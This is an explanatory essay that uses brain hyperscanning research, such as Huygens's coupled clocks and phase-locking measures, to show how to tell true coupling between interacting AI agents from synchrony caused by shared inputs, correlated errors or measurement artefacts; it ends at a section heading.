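# What inter-brain synchrony research teaches about measuring coupling between interacting AI agents

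## What hyperscanning measures and what coupling means

Hyperscanning records brain activity from two or more people at the same time, usually while they talk, play or work together. Neuroscientists use it to study social interaction, because recording one person shows only one side of it. They often find that activity in the two brains rises and falls together. A statistical relation like this between two signals is called synchrony, whatever its cause. Coupling means that activity in one brain affects activity in the other, through speech, gesture or some other route. Synchrony can occur without coupling, and much of the field's work on methods is aimed at distinguishing them. People who build multi-agent AI systems have the same problem, since their agents may behave alike because they influence each other or only because they are similar.

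### Three ways to record a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a neuron receives a signal from another neuron, the voltage at its input changes slightly for about 30 milliseconds, long enough for the changes in many neighbouring cells to overlap and add up. *EEG in Education* describes these voltage changes, in the pyramid-shaped cells of the cortex, as the main source of the EEG signal. EEG tracks brain activity from one millisecond to the next, but it measures the cortex much better than the structures beneath it, and even small movements of the eyes or face disturb the signal. The signal contains rhythms, and the one that matters most in what follows is alpha, at about 10 cycles per second (10 hertz).

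Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and a cap detects the change by shining near-infrared light into the head and measuring the light that returns. According to *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025), the method reaches about 2 centimetres deep, and most devices resolve areas of 25 to 30 millimetres and take 5 to 10 measurements a second. The blood response peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire, so frequent sampling does not make fNIRS a fast measure of neural activity. Heart rate and breathing also alter the signal, which is a problem for studies of pairs because two people who get excited at the same moment may both show a rise that has little to do with brain activity. But people can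 move about and face each other while wearing the cap, and fNIRS has become the most common choice for hyperscanning.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the same blood response by its magnetic effects. It covers the whole brain, including deep structures, at a resolution of about 3 millimetres, and typically takes one image every two or three seconds. Each participant has to lie still inside their own scanner. Hyperscanning studies with fMRI are still rare, and a systematic review by Berni and Zapparoli (2026) covered 28 of them.

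### How a two-person experiment runs

Lodrant, Van De Ville and colleagues (2026), in *Interbrain synchrony analysis for fNIRS*, describe a typical design. Each pair does a task together and, in another condition, a similar task without interacting. The researchers compute a synchrony score for each pair in each condition and test whether the score is higher when the pair interacts. With EEG, each participant wears a separate set of electrodes, and a common server keeps the recordings in parallel. With fMRI, the partners cannot sit together, so the laboratory has to connect them remotely. In *Neural substrates of shared visual experiences*, cameras, microphones and headphones connected two scanners so that 22 pairs of strangers could see and talk to each other live.

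Montague and colleagues introduced the word "hyperscanning" in 2002 with an fMRI study of a guessing game, which showed that two scanners could record one game. A sender saw a red or green screen and reported a colour to a receiver, who had to judge whether the report was true. The receiver earned a reward for a correct judgement, and otherwise the sender did. *The two-brain approach* (Konvalinka and Roepstorff, 2012) gives the main result as coherence between the two brains, meaning a steady relation at a given frequency. It occurred at 0.04 hertz, or one cycle every 25 seconds, which was also the base frequency of the game. A player who simply reacted to each new round would produce a 25-second rhythm with or without any influence from the partner, so the finding is compatible with coupling but does not require it.

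The first EEG study in this line followed four years later. Babiloni, Cincotti and colleagues (2006), in *Hypermethods for EEG hyperscanning*, recorded groups of three and four people during cooperative games and reported "causal links" between the prefrontal areas (at the front of the brain) of different players. The usual method for finding such links in this early work, partial directed coherence, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. One signal can help to predict another without influencing it, for instance when both follow a third signal and one does so with a longer delay. Researchers had also recorded two brains with EEG before this study; *Reviewing digital collaborative interactions with multimodal hyperscanning through an ever-growing database* mentions an earlier report of synchronized alpha activity in identical twins.

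### Huygens's clocks

Christiaan Huygens's pendulum clocks are the standard illustration of the difference between synchrony and coupling. In February 1665, the Dutch physicist noticed that two of his clocks were swinging in exact opposition, one pendulum moving left whenever the other moved right. He hung two clocks from a board laid across the backs of two chairs. *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes* (Goldsztein, Nadeau and Strogatz, 2020) reports that they settled into opposition within about thirty minutes, however he started them. When he disturbed one pendulum, the pair returned to opposition within half an hour. When he moved the clocks to opposite sides of the room, they gradually drifted out of step, and one lost 5 seconds a day against the other, according to Science News' *Staying in Step*.

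Huygens first suspected air currents and later settled on the support. Each swing moves the support very slightly, and that movement nudges the other pendulum. In the equations in Goldsztein and colleagues, the second pendulum affects the first only through the acceleration of the support, which depends on both pendulums. The effect grows with the ratio *m*/*M*, where *m* is the mass of one pendulum and *M* the mass of the clocks and support together. *Huygens' clocks revisited* (Willms, Kitanov and Langford, 2017) shows that as the support becomes infinitely heavy, it stops moving and the clocks are no longer coupled. The support is the channel between the clocks, but watching the pendulums swing for a few seconds would not reveal whether it transmits anything.

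*The sympathy of two pendulum clocks* (Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues, 2016) reports a modern repeat with two large clocks, each with a 5-kilogram pendulum weight, on one wooden structure. After about half an hour the pendulums swung together, this time in the same direction, and both clocks had slowed from 0.5003 hertz, the rate of an uncoupled clock, to 0.4935 hertz, a loss of about 47 seconds an hour. The slowing is another sign of coupling, because two clocks that were merely similar would keep their own rates. But the stiffness of the structure and the energy it absorbs also affect the rate, so the slowing can't be attributed entirely to mutual influence.

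### Four kinds of synchrony

Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, uses the clocks to distinguish four situations that can look the same in a recording. Each has a causal diagram in which an arrow means "affects".

In reciprocal synchrony, each system influences the other (A ⇄ B). Examples include Huygens's clocks on their board and two people who tap their fingers in time while each hears the other. In an experiment that Konvalinka and Roepstorff describe, each tapper kept adjusting to the partner's previous tap, so one sped up as the other slowed down.

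In one-way synchrony, which Burgess calls "driven", A affects B but not the reverse (A → B). In a charades study, one person gestured words in a scanner and another later watched the gestures on video. Activity in the gesturer's brain preceded similar activity in the viewer's. The viewer could not affect the gesturer, who had already finished.

In induced synchrony, a third factor, D, influences both A and B (D → A and D → B), and A and B do not influence each other. The usual example is two people watching the same film, and ample evidence shows that their brain activity becomes similar.

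Coincidental synchrony occurs without any causal link between the two systems. Burgess gives the example of two adults in separate rooms, each with an alpha rhythm near 10 hertz. Over a short period, the two rhythms will keep a fairly constant phase relation because they have nearly the same frequency. Huygens's separated clocks did the same. They drifted apart by 5 seconds a day, or about 0.003 seconds a minute, which is far too little for an onlooker to see.

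A single synchrony score cannot separate these cases. The phase-locking value, a common score for EEG, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how steady the gap between two rhythms' positions in their cycles is. If two unconnected people have alpha rhythms at exactly 10.0 and 10.1 hertz, the faster rhythm gains a tenth of a cycle in one second, and the phase-locking value over that second is 0.98. Over ten seconds it gains a full cycle and the value falls to 0. Several of the studies that Burgess reviews used segments shorter than 0.8 seconds and then averaged the scores, but averaging many values near 0.98 still gives a value near 0.98. A longer recording would expose this coincidence, but it would not reveal that a film or a metronome was keeping both people in step throughout. The score is calculated from only the two signals, and all four diagrams can produce a steady gap.

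A low score doesn't reliably show that coupling is absent, either. The finger-tappers were clearly coupled, yet their tap intervals at the same moment were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive only when the researchers compared each person's intervals with the partner's previous ones.

The diagrams differ in what would happen if somebody intervened. Pushing clock A shifts clock B if the coupling is reciprocal or runs from A to B. Pushing B shifts A only if the coupling is reciprocal or runs from B to A. If the clocks are in step because of an outside driver or a coincidence, neither push affects the other clock. Huygens's own push was not decisive, because a pendulum that returns to step could be following an outside vibration. To test for coupling, he needed to check whether the clock he did not touch had shifted.

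Valencia and Froese (2020), in *What binds us*, see this problem as less serious for hyperscanning. They reserve the term "true" synchronization for the reciprocal case and argue that many EEG studies have found it. They cite evidence from pilots and co-pilots in a flight simulator, whose brains showed high connectivity during takeoff and landing and much less during cruise, when the two worked independently. Coupling would produce this pattern, but takeoff and landing may also give both pilots more of the same events to react to at the same moments. The argument therefore rests heavily on the further finding that randomly matched pilots showed no significant connectivity.

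### The same four cases with AI agents

Konvalinka and Roepstorff compare Montague's game to two people texting, each of whom has to wait for a message before answering. They meant this as a limitation, since it leaves out the continuous adjustment of a face-to-face meeting, but AI agents normally exchange messages in turn.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. An agent is a language model together with a program that gives it a task, carries out its actions and returns the results. The model's context is everything it receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and file contents. As the network processes the context, each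 layer computes lists of numbers called hidden states, and those from the last layer determine the probabilities. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save the hidden states, which are the closest thing an agent has to a brain recording.

Two settings, the sampling temperature and the random seed, govern the choice of token. The model gives each candidate a score *z*, and the software makes its probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the top candidate. The seed is the number that initializes the random number generator used for these draws. With the same model, context, settings and seed, the output will usually repeat word for word, although small differences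 in the order of the computer's arithmetic can change it. Two agents often run on the same model and begin with nearly the same instructions, which makes them more alike than any two people.

When two agents converse, agent A produces a message and the surrounding program copies it into agent B's context. B's model then computes a reply, which the program copies into A's context. In this ordinary set-up, only text passes between the agents, not hidden states. The message is the counterpart of Huygens's board, and A cannot affect B before it arrives. Researchers can log everything that passes along this channel, which is an advantage over studying people, provided they have not overlooked a second channel such as a shared file.

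Two agents that negotiate a price are a reciprocal pair, A ⇄ B, as long as each offer changes the next one. If one agent writes a report and another summarises it, and the writer never sees the summary, the influence runs one way, A → B. Two agents that give the same answer to the same prompt in separate sessions show induced similarity, with the prompt playing the role of the film. Common training data is also a shared input, but the agents receive it much earlier.

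Agents can also synchronize by coincidence. Two coding agents on unrelated projects may both read the files, write a plan, make edits and run the tests. Someone who lines up their logs will see the amount of editing rise and fall together, although neither agent affects the other and nothing outside sets their pace. The similarity may still have a common origin, since both agents may have learned the routine from similar training data, just as Huygens's clocks had the same maker. Synchrony therefore counts as induced here only if something acts on both agents during the recording and fixes their timing, and as coincidence if they would have kept similar time anyway.

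Real cases mix these causes. Two negotiating agents may run on the same model, start from the same instructions, take turns on a fixed schedule and also respond to each other's offers. Some of their synchrony would then remain even if neither received the other's messages.

The remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a company has two agents check the same code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses were independent, 1% of the faults would get past both. Instead, the company finds that 10% do, so the agents are missing the same ones. This may be because they share a model and a prompt. In that case, stopping the messages between them will not help, and the company needs a second checker that works differently, perhaps another model or a person. Alternatively, the second agent may see the first one's verdict and go along with it. Another model might do the same, so the simpler fix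 is to have the second agent commit to a verdict before it receives the first one's.

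## How shared inputs produce synchrony without interaction

A film can make activity in two people's brains rise and fall together even if they never meet. Hasson, Nir and colleagues (2004), in *Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision*, scanned five people separately with fMRI while each watched the same 30 minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. The viewers could look wherever they liked and only had to report the plot afterwards.

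The researchers aligned the five viewers' brains to a common map of voxels, small cubes of tissue whose activity was recorded over time. They then tested whether each voxel's activity in one viewer predicted the activity of the corresponding voxel in another. Across the ten pairs of viewers, the correlation was significant in an average of about 29% of the cortical surface, extending well beyond the areas that process sight and sound. When five people lay in the dark with their eyes closed, almost none of the cortex correlated, so scanner noise and data processing can't explain the result. The dark recordings lasted only 10 minutes, which makes weak correlations harder to detect, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

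Inter-subject correlation measures how strongly activity in a region of one person's brain correlates over time with activity in the same region of another person's brain when both people receive the same stimulus.

Part of the similarity came from a response across much of the cortex that peaked at gunshots, explosions and surprising plot turns. After Hasson and colleagues removed this response, 24% of the cortex still correlated across viewers, because particular regions responded to particular content. In a region that responds to faces, 15 of the 16 highest peaks coincided with faces on the screen. Other regions, including prefrontal areas, consistently showed no correlation.

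A significant correlation can still be weak. *High performers demonstrate greater neural synchrony than low performers across behavioral domains* reports average correlations across the whole brain of only 0.06 and 0.04 in two groups of film viewers. The highest value for any region was 0.27, in the visual cortex. If a hyperscanning study finds correlations of this size with the same measure, a shared stimulus alone could explain them.

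### A shared signal plus private noise

Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, divide a viewer's signal into three parts: the response to the stimulus that all viewers share; the viewer's own response to it, such as a memory that a scene brings back; and activity unrelated to the stimulus. Only the shared response raises inter-subject correlation, so a minimal model can treat the other two as private noise.

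Let *X* and *Y* be the signals of two agents, *D* the shared input, and *P* and *Q* their private noise:

*X* = *D* + *P*

*Y* = *D* + *Q*

*D*, *P* and *Q* are independent of one another, and nothing passes between the agents. The only term that *X* and *Y* have in common is *D*, so their covariance equals the variance of *D*. If *P* and *Q* have the same variance, the correlation is

*r* = var(*D*) / (var(*D*) + var(*P*)).

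When the shared input and the noise have equal variances, *r* = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. When the shared input has four times the variance of the noise, *r* = 0.8. A correlation of 0.06, like the whole-brain average above, corresponds to noise with about 15 times the variance of the shared input.

Conditioning on the shared input means asking how *X* and *Y* are related once *D* is known. In this model, subtracting *D* from both signals leaves *P* and *Q*, which have a correlation of zero. With real data, a researcher would estimate how strongly each signal follows *D*, subtract that part and correlate what remains. The result is the partial correlation:

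*r*(*XY* given *D*) = (*r*(*XY*) − *r*(*XD*) × *r*(*YD*)) / √((1 − *r*(*XD*)²) × (1 − *r*(*YD*)²)).

With equal variances, each signal correlates with *D* at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The product of these two correlations is 0.5, the same as the correlation between *X* and *Y*, so the partial correlation controlling for *D* is zero. If the first agent influenced the second, some of *P* would appear in *Y*, and the partial correlation would usually differ from zero.

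This works only for inputs that the researcher has measured. Suppose both viewers also hear building work outside, and nobody records it. Call this noise *U* and give it the same variance as the other terms. The correlation between the viewers rises to 2/3, and subtracting the film reduces it only to 1/2. A researcher who thought the film was the only shared input might mistake the remaining 1/2 for coupling. Measuring the film badly has a similar effect. Even without *U*, if the measurement error has as much variance as *D*, a correlation of 1/3 remains.

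Conditioning on shared inputs can also remove too much. When one person in a conversation speaks, both hear the speech, so it is a shared input. But it is also how the speaker affects the listener, so conditioning on it would remove the coupling too.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply nearly the same model to AI. They gave 15 language models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate and collected 2.5 million answers from teams whose members had not yet communicated. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and a remainder. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so the average error on each question accounted for about nine tenths of the variance.

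When Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted only the average error for each question, the correlation between team-mates' errors was as high as 0.65 in one model. When they subtracted the average for each question and each run, it fell to between −0.01 and 0.03. Some runs used a different version of the prompt, and all members of a team received the same version. Someone who didn't know about the two versions could have concluded that the team-mates were influencing each other, although they hadn't yet exchanged any messages.

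### Synchrony follows timing more than content

In *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, Varlet and Grootswagers (2024) tested whether the synchrony score of two people who share an input depends on what that input is. They used EEG recordings of 48 people who had each looked alone at pictures of objects from 40 categories, such as bees and benches. From these recordings they simulated 10,000 hyperscanning studies, each with 24 pseudo-pairs, meaning pairs of people who never interacted but whose recordings are analysed as if they had.

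In one condition, the recordings were lined up so that both members of a pair saw the same category of object at the same time. In the other, the order was shuffled so that the partners saw different objects. The pictures still appeared at the same instant, so only the content differed.

The analysis used two synchrony scores for every combination of electrodes: the phase-locking value and amplitude correlation, which measures whether rhythms in the two brains grow stronger and weaker together. Neither score depended much on whether the two people saw the same object or different ones. About 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared, when brain responses differ most between objects, only around half of the simulated studies found significantly more synchrony for the same objects. This is probably because any picture triggers a large response with a similar time course, which the object's identity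 alters only slightly. A person looking at a bee and a person looking at a bench will therefore produce similar waves if the pictures appear at the same time.

Varlet and Grootswagers propose comparing the information that each brain represents. For each person, their method, interbrain representational similarity analysis, measures how much the responses to every pair of objects differ. With 40 categories, this gives a table of 780 differences. The method then correlates the two people's tables. If, in both people, the responses to a bee and a bird are alike but those to a bee and a bench are very different, the tables will agree on this even if the two people's brain waves look nothing alike. The method distinguished same from different objects in more than 80% of the simulations.

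The 10,000 simulations all reused the same 48 people, so they are not independent experiments. Results from brief pictures may also not apply to conversation. Nobody in the data interacted, so the data do not support Varlet and Grootswagers' conclusion that synchrony cannot be a causal mechanism of social interaction. But their warning about timing is important for later controls. Earlier studies found that synchrony falls when researchers pair people who did not interact with each other, perhaps because re-pairing misaligns the timing of events rather than because it separates people who were exchanging information.

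Like the old method, the new one can give a high score without coupling. These pseudo-pairs represented similar information because they had seen similar pictures. A high score therefore rules out common timing as the whole explanation, but not a shared input. The method also works best when people see many different stimuli at known times, which conversations do not provide. *Collaborative rule learning promotes interbrain information alignment* has since extended it to people who did interact.

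Comparing content would also tell apart two coding agents that follow the same routine on unrelated projects. But if both were repairing the same database, their content would match whether or not they had communicated.

### What AI agents share

Two AI agents can share much more than the half hour of pictures and sound that two people share in a film study. They can have nearly everything in common, including the weights of their neural networks.

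| Shared input | How it makes agents alike |
|---|---|
| Identical or related weights (the numbers that a network learns in training) | Identical weights turn the same context into almost the same probabilities. Models adapted from a common ancestor keep many of its habits. |
| Overlapping training data | Separately trained models learn the same facts, phrases and mistakes. |
| System prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) | It gives the agents the same role, goal, format and often vocabulary. |
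| Transcript | Each agent's next output depends on the same text. |
| Tools | One search engine returns the same pages to both agents, and one faulty test approves the same faulty code. |
| Environment | A changed file, a new price or a clock reaches both agents at once. |
| Feedback | The same rewards in training, or the same test results during a task, push the agents towards the same behaviour. |
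| Random seed | The same random numbers affect the choice of token at the same steps. |

Shared weights and training data make agents respond in the same way to later inputs, though they do not set the timing of anything themselves. In the minimal model, they increase the share of each signal that comes from *D*. A shared transcript is harder to classify because, when the agents wrote it themselves, it is also the channel through which they interact. The same problem arises in studies of hidden states. A shared environment can make agents alike without any messages, since two agents that explore the same world in silence will come across the same things.

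A shared string of digits can synchronize agents even if it has nothing to do with the task. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, put agents in groups of four and asked each to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The groups did best when about a third of their members took part. Each prompt also contained a random 32-digit code as an identifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the code as a number and to take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range.

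With a separate code for each agent, this works about as well as rolling dice. Four independent agents that each take part with probability 1/3 will all make the same choice in (1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴, or 21%, of groups. When Ezaki and colleagues gave all four agents the same code, 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous. The average rate of participation hardly changed, so checking agents one at a time would not have revealed that their choices were correlated. Identical prompts alone were not enough to produce this correlation in Sol. Without any code, 39% of its groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected from independent choices at the observed rate.

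Inputs that look different can also contain a shared input. In another condition, each agent had its own code, but every code began with the time of its creation, which was the same to the millisecond. These leading digits put all the codes in the lowest third, and about 95% of the agents took part. A researcher who checked only whether the codes were distinct would have missed the shared digits. When agents with a shared code were told to choose at random and independently of one another, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous.

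Sharing a random seed can have a similar effect. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had single models answer the same set of questions many times. When every answer had its own seed, Ali detected no tendency for particular questions to go right or wrong together. That tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed, because a random number that favoured answer "B" at a given step could favour it in many questions at once. A shared set of worked examples in the prompt also produced it. Ali compared questions, not agents, but two agents with the same seed would also receive the same random numbers.

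When models give similar answers to open-ended requests, it can be hard to separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they pointed in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen series, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, produced identical mottos.

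But randomly paired answers mostly respond to different prompts, so this comparison includes the effect of the prompt. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so the prompt accounts for much of the similarity. It doesn't account for all of it, because pairs of repeated answers from one model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

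Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 models from three companies for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. The models may have become too uniform, or they may reflect human writing, in which the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. We would need comparable answers from people to tell which explanation is right.

### Errors that different models have in common

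Agreement between accurate models is weak evidence that they share anything else, because both may simply be right. The correct answer acts as a shared input, so researchers look at wrong answers instead.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. In one public set of test results, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

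A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Agreement this close suggests that the models have related weights or something equivalent, but outsiders cannot check this.

The questions can also cause shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was wrong but attractive. Such an option might mislead people as well. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail together.

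Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only modestly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation between errors of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of tests. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to predict from models' hidden states whether a claim was true. The classifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But two classifiers accepted the same false claim almost as often across families (8.9%) as within them (9.8%), because that rate also depends on how often each classifier is wrong. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, so using hidden states did not remove the problem.

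Using models from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers. On one test, leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and one with openly available weights was only 0.07. These results are consistent with the finding that accurate models make similar mistakes, but they don't show why.

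A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* carries roughly as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

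Pairwise correlations can understate failures of this kind. Chen found that 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions were missed by all 67 models, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but the gap is what we would expect if something occasionally affected all the models at once.

People share education, culture and news, so their errors correlate too, but apparently less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

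In a brain study, an experimenter can show everyone the same film and subtract its effect. Nobody outside the AI companies can subtract the effect of training data in this way for the companies' leading models, because outsiders do not have a full record of that data. An experimenter can still hold training constant by using the same models in agents that interact and in agents that do not.

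## How synchrony measures can report coupling that is absent

Two brains can get a high synchrony score even when they are not coupled and no shared event, such as a film, keeps them in step. The score itself may be the cause, because several popular measures stay well above zero when coupling is zero. Hakim, De Felice and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification of inter-brain coupling*, counted 27 methods in 215 hyperscanning studies. Burgess tested five methods on signals with known coupling and on people who had never interacted.

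### Five scores

The phase of a rhythm is its position in its cycle, expressed as an angle. Let *φ*ₜ and *ψ*ₜ be the phases of two signals at time *t*, in a recording with *N* time points. The phase-locking value (PLV) is then

PLV = |(1/*N*) Σ exp(*i*(*φ*ₜ − *ψ*ₜ))|.

Each term in the sum is an arrow of length 1 whose direction is the phase gap at one moment. If the gap never changes, all the arrows point the same way and their average has a length of 1. If the gap takes every value equally often, the arrows cancel and the average has a length of 0. Most hyperscanning studies average over time within a recording. When an experiment repeats a stimulus, researchers can instead average over the repetitions, comparing the phases at the same delay after each presentation.

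Coherence measures how consistently two signals keep the same relation at a given frequency across segments of a recording. It also runs from 0 to 1. With one segment there is nothing to compare, and coherence is always 1. With ten segments, coherence between two unrelated noise signals still averages about 0.1 on the commonly used squared scale.

Partial directed coherence uses a model that predicts each signal's next value from the past values of both. The score from A to B is the weight of A's past in the prediction of B at a given frequency, relative to A's total weight in the model. Each pair has one score for each direction.

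Circular correlation adapts the ordinary correlation coefficient to angles:

*r* = Σ sin(*φ*ₜ − *φ̄*) sin(*ψ*ₜ − *ψ̄*) / √(Σ sin²(*φ*ₜ − *φ̄*) × Σ sin²(*ψ*ₜ − *ψ̄*)),

where *φ̄* and *ψ̄* are the average phases. The products in the numerator are positive when both phases are ahead of their averages or both are behind. The idea is that the score should be high only if irregularities in one rhythm go together with irregularities in the other.

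Mutual information measures how much knowing one phase reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero for independent signals and can detect relations that a correlation would miss. Burgess estimated it from the distances between neighbouring data points and rescaled it to range from 0 to 1.

### Two rhythms at nearly the same frequency

The earlier example of two unconnected rhythms at 10.0 and 10.1 hertz is one case of a general formula. For two steady rhythms whose frequencies differ by *d* hertz, averaging the arrows over *T* seconds gives

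PLV = |sin(π*dT*) / (π*dT*)|.

With *d* = 0.1 and *T* = 1, this is 0.309 / 0.314, or the 0.98 given earlier. The value falls to 0.86 over three seconds, 0.64 over five, and 0 over ten.

Few pairs of people match this closely. *Inter-brain functional connectivity* (Avendano-Diaz, Sothmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates from earlier measurements that about 95% of randomly chosen pairs have alpha rhythms more than 0.1 hertz apart, and that 52% differ by more than 1 hertz. Two steady rhythms 1 hertz apart have a phase-locking value of 0 over one second.

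Real alpha rhythms speed up and slow down, and researchers usually filter the recording to a narrow band before they compute the phases. The phase gap between two filtered signals changes slowly, so one second contains only a few independent values. For *n* independent random gaps, the phase-locking value averages about 0.89/√*n*, which is 0.40 for five gaps and 0.09 for a hundred. A short recording can therefore give a sizeable score even when the two frequencies are not especially close.

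Differences in frequency can also hide a relation between two rhythms. In simulations by Avendano-Diaz and colleagues, the amplitudes of two rhythms rose and fell identically, yet the phase-locking value and coherence dropped sharply as the rhythms' frequencies moved apart. Amplitude correlation, which ignores phase, barely changed. The identical amplitude patterns made this an ideal case for amplitude correlation, which in real recordings would also pick up a shared stimulus or shared noise.

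### Simulations with no coupling

Burgess judged each score by whether it was zero when coupling was zero, rose as coupling rose, and did not depend on how regular either rhythm was by itself.

The simulations used pairs of rhythms with an average frequency of 10 hertz. Burgess started with perfectly regular cycles and moved each one slightly earlier or later by a random amount. Larger shifts made the rhythm less regular. Coupling was the correlation between the two rhythms' shifts, which Burgess set at levels from 0 to 0.8. Each combination of coupling and regularity had 100 pairs of 100-second recordings. For the phase-locking value and circular correlation, Burgess followed common practice by scoring segments of about one second and averaging the results.

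When coupling was zero and regularity was close to that of real EEG, coherence was 0.65, the phase-locking value was 0.58 and partial directed coherence was 0.19. Circular correlation was close to zero, and mutual information was slightly above zero.

The regularity of the two rhythms accounts for most of the 0.58. When two phases are independent, the phase-locking value over a long recording is the product of two numbers, each of which measures how tightly one phase clusters around its expected value. At this level of regularity, both numbers are 0.70, so the product is 0.49. The rest probably comes from the short segments and the smooth curve that Burgess fitted between one cycle and the next. For the most regular rhythms in the simulations, the product is 0.87, even though there is no coupling.

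Burgess compares the phase-locking value to an attempt to measure a correlation through the variance of a difference. For two ordinary variables *x* and *y* with standard deviations *σ*(*x*) and *σ*(*y*) and correlation *ρ*,

var(*x* − *y*) = *σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)² − 2*ρσ*(*x*)*σ*(*y*).

If the difference between two variables varies little, the variables may be related, or it may only be that neither varies much. For example, the variance of the difference is 0.5 when both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.75, but also when both standard deviations are 0.5 and the correlation is zero. Likewise, a steady phase gap between two rhythms may mean that they adjust to each other, or only that both are regular.

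Burgess then divided the variation in each score by cause. In the table, "coupling" is the percentage due to the true relation between the rhythms, which should be as high as possible. "Regularity" is the percentage due to how regular the rhythms were, which should be near zero. The rest is random error or a combined effect of coupling and regularity.

| Score | Coupling (no delay) | Regularity (no delay) | Coupling (0.1 s delay) | Regularity (0.1 s delay) |
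|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 18.2 | 77.3 | 16.7 | 78.4 |
| Partial directed coherence, 1 to 2 | 1.2 | 85.8 | 39.5 | 56.9 |
| Partial directed coherence, 2 to 1 | 0.4 | 86.4 | 22.1 | 55.3 |
| Phase-locking value | 15.6 | 76.2 | 0.8 | 97.8 |
| Circular correlation | 99.0 | 0.3 | 62.7 | 2.1 |
| Mutual information | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When coupling acted without delay, regularity accounted for about five times as much of the variation in the phase-locking value as coupling did. Circular correlation responded almost entirely to coupling.

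Circular correlation did less well when Burgess made each shift in one rhythm reappear in the other a tenth of a second later, which is one full cycle at 10 hertz. Coupling's share of the measure's variation fell from 99.0% to 62.7%, and random error's share rose from 0.6% to 33.8%. Even 62.7% may be too high, because the simulated signal runs smoothly from each cycle to the next. The points in between therefore contain traces of both cycles, which gave circular correlation some information about the delayed relation. Mutual information, which Burgess calculated from only one point per cycle, lacked this information and detected nothing. Partial directed coherence, which is designed for delays, improved, but regularity still accounted for more than half of its variation.

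It takes time to hear and understand what someone says, so delays are normal in conversation. A researcher can calculate synchrony at many delays and keep the highest score. But the highest of many chance values is larger than a typical one, so this also raises the scores of unconnected signals.

We should not expect 0.58 for every pair of strangers. The shifts in Burgess's simulations did not build up from one cycle to the next, so both rhythms kept exactly the same average frequency for the full 100 seconds. Most real pairs differ in frequency, so Burgess's recordings of people are an important check.

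### Ten people recorded alone

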